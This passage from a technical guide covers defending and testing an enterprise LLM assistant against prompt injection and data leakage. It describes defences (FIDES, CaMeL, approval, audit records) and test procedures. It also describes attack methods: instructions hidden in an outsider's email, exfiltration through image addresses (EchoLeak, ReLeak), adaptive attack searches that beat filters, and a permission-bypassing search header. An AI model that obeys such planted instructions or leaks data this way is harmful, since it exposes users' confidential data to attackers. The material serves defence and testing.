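For such questions, the developer could relax the separation and instead have the software switch off every outbound channel and all further searches once outside text enters the prompt. They would stay off until the conversation ends. Ann would get her comparison as plain text, and Carl could influence only its content. If she then wanted the assistant to look something up online, she would have to start a new conversation.

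Outside text is hard to identify. A filter on the sender's address catches Carl's email but misses Bob's message forwarding it and a contract that Carl's firm drafted and Ann saved in the contracts folder. In the Rovo case, the user herself uploaded the guide. To handle such text, the software has to record where it came from and keep that record with the text when people and programs copy it.

### Asking the user first

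The assistant could ask Ann before it sends anything. This suits rare actions with a clear recipient, such as sending an email or sharing a file. Ordinary code should write the question and show the exact address and text, because a summary by the LLM could leave out the part Carl added.

Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak or the attacks through images and files in ReLeak, because the software didn't treat loading a picture or processing a saved file as an action that needs approval. Copilot Cowork similarly didn't require approval for messages to the user herself. A developer who relies on approval has to find every outbound channel first, as with a list of permitted addresses.

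Approval also has the same limits here as it had for draft replies. Ann can miss a disguised figure, and she may come to approve out of habit. Approval works best when another mechanism clears the routine cases first, so that she sees only the unusual ones.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control can stop data the user may read from reaching an attacker. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the label before sending the data anywhere. Security researchers developed the idea for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

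Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft did so in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called FIDES. Its labels record two things: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. If the software combines data a and b, with permitted readers R(a) and R(b), the permitted readers of the result are

R(a) ∩ R(b),

and the result is trusted only if both a and b are. The label on Carl's email says that it is untrusted and that Ann and Carl may read it. The label on a competitor's contract says that it is trusted and that the 40 people in purchasing may read it. A text based on both is untrusted, and only Ann may read it.

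FIDES applies two rules before the assistant uses a tool. If the action has consequences, such as sending mail, untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to take it. If the action sends data to someone, that person must be permitted to read it. The second rule resembles the all-participants rule for replies and group chats, but applies to each piece of data instead of the whole search.

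Any text in the prompt can influence the answer, so a simple version would mark the whole conversation untrusted once it included Carl's email. Ann could then no longer get the assistant to send anything.

FIDES delays this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. When a search returns Carl's email, the software stores it under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the model only the name. The model can still use a tool to file the email in a folder without reading it. It can also have a second LLM without tools answer a question about the email in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the main model needs the text itself, it can open the email, and the conversation then takes on the email's label.

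Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks and report that it could complete a broad range of them while enforcing these guarantees. An injection can still cause FIDES to block a legitimate task by making the task's data untrusted.

### Carl's email in CaMeL

CaMeL goes further by having the model write the whole plan before it reads any documents. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using one LLM to plan and another, without tools, to read untrusted text.

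Suppose Ann asks the assistant to answer Carl's latest email with the end date of his firm's contract. The planning LLM receives her request and a list of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
email    = latest_email(from="Carl")
contract = find_contract("Carl's firm")
end      = read(contract, "end date", type=date)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=end)
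```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning LLM. It fetches the contract and gives it to the reading LLM, which has to return a date. The interpreter rejects any other output.

Carl's email may contain an instruction to find the competitor's prices, but in this program no LLM reads the email. Even if one did, the plan has no step that searches for other contracts, and nothing in the email can add one.

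A fixed plan isn't enough, though, because an attacker can also change the data that the plan uses. The plan might take the recipient's address from the text of an email, for example, and Carl could write a different address there. The steps would be exactly those Ann wanted, and the message would go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
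|---|---|---|
| `email` | Carl | Ann and Carl |
| `contract` | Contracts folder | The 40 people in purchasing |
| `end` | `contract` | The 40 people in purchasing |

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter compares the recipient with the readers of `end`. Carl isn't among them, so the interpreter stops and can ask Ann for permission. She sees one date and one address, and she knows she asked for this. The same check would have caught an attempt to send the date to an address she had never seen.

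CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. In the median case, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, because the planning LLM has to write code and sometimes correct it.

### What labels don't prevent

Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL's security provable. For the order of the steps and the flow of labelled data between tools, which the proof covers, that is a much stronger claim than a low attack rate. The proof doesn't cover false answers. If the reading LLM has to find the end date in an email from Carl, Carl can make it return the wrong date, and CaMeL will pass that date on with a correct label.

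Fixed answer types reduce how much data can leak, but rarely prevent leaks entirely. Suppose a task gives the reading LLM both Carl's email and a competitor's contract. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit. A date in the next ten years has about 3,650 possible values, enough for any three-digit number, so it could encode a unit price from the contract. The label would still make the interpreter stop before sending the answer to Carl, but Ann might well approve it because it looks like a date.

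Data can also leak through what the program does. If the program opens Carl's website only when the contract ends this year, Carl can tell from a visit that it does, even though the request contains no data from the contract. CaMeL has a stricter mode that prevents this by treating the request as if it contained the data used in the condition, but this mode also blocks more legitimate tasks. Leaks through timing and error messages are harder to prevent.

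Displaying the answer needs the same care as sending an email. Ann may read the contract, so the interpreter will let the program show her the text. If her browser then loads an image from an address in that text, the request sends the data out, and that step isn't part of the program the interpreter checks. A developer who uses CaMeL therefore still needs the list of permitted addresses.

A fixed plan, like a list of folders chosen in advance, can't cover a request to deal with whatever Carl asks for. FIDES can work one step at a time, but it faces the same choice once it has to open the email.

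The labels also have to be right. Someone must write the rules for every tool and keep them up to date as the company adds new tools. If a colleague pastes Carl's untrusted paragraph into an internal report, it will probably become trusted text unless the word processor also tracks labels.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click, but here the planner writes out all the steps in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a standard test, a far larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. The design also allows a new attack, in which the attacker alters the page so that the agent takes a branch that the plan allows but the user doesn't want.

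### What a customer can control

A company can use any of these methods in an assistant it builds itself, but it can't rewrite a product it buys, such as Copilot or Rovo. Willison points out that designs for application developers don't help people who combine finished tools, and he advises these users to avoid having all three conditions at once.

The company's firewall can stop Ann's browser from contacting Carl's server, but in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, Microsoft's own machines made the final request. The firewall could log at most a routine connection from Ann's browser to Teams or Bing. ThaiCERT suggests looking for unusual connections to Bing's image search, which might reveal an attack like SearchLeak afterwards.

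The customer can limit what the assistant reads by excluding the most sensitive files and correcting permissions that are too broad. If the product allows it, the customer can also run separate assistants for mail and for contracts, although Ann would then have to copy facts between them herself.

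## Testing whether the limits hold

To test its assistant, the company needs two test accounts with Ann's and Bob's rights, some invented files and a small web server of its own. The order of the tests matters. For example, if the store never receives Ann's identity, timing how quickly it applies a change to her rights is pointless.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
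| 1. Ask the same question as Ann and as Bob | Each retrieves only documents that he or she may open | A shared service account, or ACLs that the index copied wrongly |
| 2. Search for marked files | No mark from a file Ann can't open reaches her | An unchecked read, a shared cache or a summary with too wide an ACL |
| 3. Send faulty tokens | The store returns an error or only public documents | A disabled token check, or a fallback to a service account |
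| 4. Revoke access | The document disappears from results within the promised time | A type of change that the index misses, or an old cached answer |
| 5. Try every outbound channel | The test server receives nothing | A channel that the developer overlooked |
| 6. Plant a harmless instruction | The LLM follows it less often than a limit set in advance | A weak model or filter |

### Comparing what Ann and Bob retrieve

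The tester asks about next year's staffing budget as Bob, then as Ann, and compares the IDs of the documents the assistant retrieved each time. The IDs should come from the search software's log, because an LLM asked for its sources may omit some or invent others.

Comparing only the answers would miss leaks, because the assistant may put a salary file into Ann's prompt without mentioning it in the answer. In Thornton's test, the models repeated only some of the leaked names. Comparing answers would also raise false alarms, since an LLM can word its answer differently each time.

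Ann should be able to open every document on her list in the store itself. The tester has to check this against the store's ACLs, not the index's copies of them, or copying errors would go unnoticed. If both lists contain the same salary files, the assistant is probably using one account for everybody. If Ann gets a full answer but her list is empty, the answer may have come from a cache she shares with Bob.

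### Using elevated read to find the cause

Sometimes Ann's list leaves out a contract she is allowed to open. In Azure AI Search, an administrator can look for the cause by running her search twice, the second time with the header `x-ms-enable-elevated-read`, which returns results regardless of permissions. If the contract appears only the second time, it is in the index but the permission check is excluding it from Ann's results. The administrator can then display the groups stored with the contract and compare them with hers. If the contract is missing both times, the indexing program may never have copied it, or the contract may be a poor match for her search.

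The header belongs only in an administrator's tool that is separate from the assistant. Microsoft lets a company define a custom role that includes the elevated-read permission, so an investigator doesn't need the standard role for programs that write to the index. The header works only on ordinary search requests, so if the assistant uses Azure's separate "retrieve" action for knowledge bases, the administrator has to reproduce its search by hand.

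The tester should also send the header with the assistant's own identity and Ann's token. If the search returns anything she can't open, the assistant's identity has a permission that the administrator should remove.

### Searching for marked files

A marked file is an invented document that contains a random code, such as 16 letters that occur nowhere else. The tester puts one in the salary folder, which Ann can't open, and another in the contracts folder, which Bob can't open. Each file also needs an invented fact, such as a salary of 61,337 for an employee who doesn't exist, because the LLM might paraphrase the file and drop the code.

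The file has to match a test question closely. If it held only the code, the search would probably rank it too low to return to anyone, and the test would pass without testing the filter. The tester therefore asks the question as Bob first and checks that the salary file's code appears in his prompt. The tester then asks it as Ann and searches for the code and the invented fact everywhere the assistant keeps text.

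| Where the salary file's mark appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Ann's prompt | The search filter failed, or a later step, such as opening an attachment, skipped the check |
| Ann's answer but not her prompt | A shared answer cache, or a model trained on the file |
| A summary that Ann can open | The assistant gave the summary a wider ACL than its source |
| A log that engineers can read | The software logs full prompts, including Bob's |

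The company can leave the marked files in place and repeat the search automatically, which also tests any tools added later. The files should cover a subject that nobody really asks about, because otherwise the invented employee may appear in Bob's budget.

### Sending faulty tokens

The tester sends these requests straight to the store, because the assistant might reject a bad token first and hide a fault in the store. Each request should use a search that matches only protected documents. The tester first sends a request with a valid token to confirm that the search finds them.

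If a request has no token, the store should return an error or only the 200 documents open to every employee. The store should reject a token that expired an hour ago; if it accepts the token, it isn't checking the expiry time. A token that has only just expired is a poor test, because some software allows a few minutes for differences between clocks. The store should also reject a genuine token that names Ann but has the lunch firm's website as its audience. If it accepts that token, it isn't checking the audience.

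One more test does go through the assistant. The tester makes the token exchange fail, for instance by blocking the connection to the identity service, and then asks about the contract as Ann. If the answer still draws on the contract, the code is probably falling back on a service account, unless it reused a cached answer or a token that was still valid.

### Timing a revocation

Microsoft doesn't say how long its search takes to apply a permission change, so the tester has to measure the delay. The tester removes Ann's test account from a contract's ACL just after an index update, when the wait is longest, and repeats her question until the contract's ID disappears from the results.

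The tester should time three changes separately: removing Ann from the contract's own ACL, removing her group from the contracts folder, and removing her from the group. The index may reflect one change and miss another. If the company updates the index every night and the contract still appears in Ann's search results after 25 hours, the update has failed or doesn't cover that type of change.

Each check needs two versions of the question, because the original wording may return a cached answer, while a new wording is more likely to trigger a new search. If only the original wording still reveals the contract, the leak comes from the cache.

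### Watching a test server

The company can test its outbound channels by replacing the LLM with a short script that always returns the same output, such as an answer containing an image address on the test server. Other versions of the script put the address in a link, save it in a file or pass it to a tool that opens web pages. The script behaves like an LLM that obeys every attacker, so the test doesn't depend on whether an attack would succeed against a real LLM, and any request that reaches the server reveals a gap in the restrictions. Each address contains a different code that identifies the channel the request came through.

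A customer can't replace the LLM in a product such as Copilot, but can openly ask the assistant to display the image. The request for the image may come from one of the vendor's machines. In ReLeak it could come after the chat had ended, so the tester should watch the server for at least a day. The script should also try permitted addresses that might fetch other addresses, since EchoLeak used one.

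The tester then restores the LLM and plants a harmless instruction that doesn't request any company data. An outside account emails Ann's test account about contract renewals, and the email contains an instruction for the assistant to include an image from the test server. When the tester, acting as Ann, asks about renewals, the retrieved IDs show whether the search found the email, the LLM's raw output shows whether it followed the instruction, and the server's log shows whether the image request reached the server. Without the IDs and the raw output, a log with no request might only mean that the search never found the email.

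Testing only one entry point can miss a weakness at another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares identical attack text placed in a tool's output and in the description that explains the tool to the LLM. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 percent of the time through the output and 74.6 percent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. Among the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 possible pairs switched order in the ranking when the entry point changed. An assistant that uses other developers' MCP tools therefore needs testing through tool descriptions as well as outputs.

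### One defect or a rate

An access check should never fail. If Ann's search returns even one salary file, the developer has a defect to fix. The tester can check every document, because the check is ordinary code. A script requests each of the company's 10,000 documents in Ann's name and should get back exactly the 1,200 she may open. At ten requests a second, this takes about 17 minutes. The result holds only for that day's software and ACLs, so the company should rerun the script after each change.

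Nobody can try every email that Carl might write, so the LLM's resistance to planted instructions can only be a rate. If n independent trials produce no success, the 95 percent upper bound p on the success rate is the value at which such a clean result would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If no injection succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

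| Trials without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A company that wants to keep the last figure near 1 percent needs about 30,000 clean trials, and the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real attacks.

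### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Repeated attacks tend to resemble one another, so the formula can overstate the risk. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within 100 attempts 63 percent of the time. The single-attempt rate was 4.7 percent, which would give about 99 percent over 100 attempts if they were independent.

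The formula can underestimate the risk from an adaptive attacker, who uses each result to choose his next text and so improves his chances. Carl can do this to some extent even from outside, because he learns which email worked when his server receives a request.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this in *AutoDojo* with a search much like Nasr and colleagues'. In each of six rounds, an LLM writes a new attack text. It has access only to the results of the earlier texts, not to the inner workings of the model or the filter.

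With GPT-4o-mini behind a filter called PIGuard, a fixed attack never succeeded, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0 percent of the time. A tester who ran only the fixed attack could have put zero successes into the formula and got a reassuring bound. That bound would not have covered new attacks Carl might write after a few failures, because it applied only to the text tested.

People can adapt attacks too. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how American and British government testers wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. They developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others. The success rate was 81 percent, compared with 11 percent for the best existing attack.

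The tester should therefore run a search like AutoDojo's against the company's own assistant. Attacks developed against other models may be too weak. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks optimised on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A tester who has to reuse existing attacks should therefore choose ones that succeeded against a more robust model.

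Test results also depend on how much of the task the user specifies. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to a document, as Ann does if she asks the assistant to deal with whatever Carl wants. Against PIGuard, the adapted attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time on such requests, compared with 17.3 percent when the user had specified the whole task. A test that uses only precise questions about renewal dates will make the assistant look safer than it is.

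### What AgentDojo and LeakDojo measure

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the published rates, tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent that is working for somebody else. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing the tasks and goals within each setting gives 629 test cases. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and all the additions are in the workspace.

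Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether the agent sent the email, because an LLM judge might fall for the same injection as the agent. The benchmark reports how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved.

The original attacks are now too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones on some models. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter added to that model would appear to work. The share of ordinary tasks completed is still informative, since PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut it by a quarter to a half on every model.

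LeakDojo tests a user who tries to copy the document collection by asking questions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six such attacks on 14 LLMs and four collections, with 200 queries per attack. The main score compares the number of different passages extracted with the most that 200 queries could have retrieved. It is roughly the product of two rates:

leakage ≈ (share of queries that make the LLM repeat retrieved text) × (different passages retrieved, as a share of the maximum).

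In one attack on the Enron emails, Gemini 3 Flash repeated text in response to every query and the search reached 88.4 percent of the maximum, so leakage was 88.3 percent. With DeepSeek-V3, leakage fell to 6.8 percent, mostly because only 12.0 percent of the queries worked on that LLM. The search still reached 75.4 percent of the maximum.

LeakDojo also shows that a filter can pass a fixed test but fail when the attack changes. In one set-up, a detector that screened questions reduced an attack's leakage from 57.5 to 0.2 percent. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the request to copy the text as part of a harmless task, leakage rose to 59.6 percent with the detector still running.

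Neither benchmark tests permissions. AgentDojo's agent works for one user and may read everything in that user's accounts. LeakDojo lets every user search the whole collection and counts a leak whenever the LLM repeats a retrieved passage. An assistant that quoted Ann's own contracts to her would therefore score badly on LeakDojo, even though she is allowed to open them. LeakDojo might also give a good score to an assistant that uses a company-wide service account, because its LLM refuses to recite text, even if the assistant would tell Ann in other words what Bob earns.

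### Keeping an audit record

After an incident, the company has to work out which documents the assistant read and who received the results. For each request, the software should record at least the following, along with the time:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Ann |
| Acting application | The contracts assistant |
| Documents read | The IDs of the contract and Carl's email |
| Recipients | Ann, Bob (copied on the reply), and any outside server contacted |

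Suppose the company discovers in March that Carl's email contained hidden instructions. An investigator searches the record for the email's ID and finds every conversation that retrieved it. The documents read in each conversation form the set Q in the formula for the size of a leak. Removing the documents that a recipient could already open at the time leaves the most that the recipient could have learned. ACLs change, so the company also has to keep their earlier versions.

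Ordinary code should write the record of what the assistant reads, because a planted document can get an LLM to leave out a source, as in EchoLeak. The record has to cover every read, including attachments and notes from the assistant's memory. Like other logs, it should hold document IDs instead of text. Even so, it can show who has been reading about redundancies, for example, so few people should have access to it.

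The tests can also check the record itself. After the test with the planted email, the record should list the email's ID and, if the image loaded, the test server. If the server received a request that the record doesn't show, the company has found a channel that its logs don't cover.
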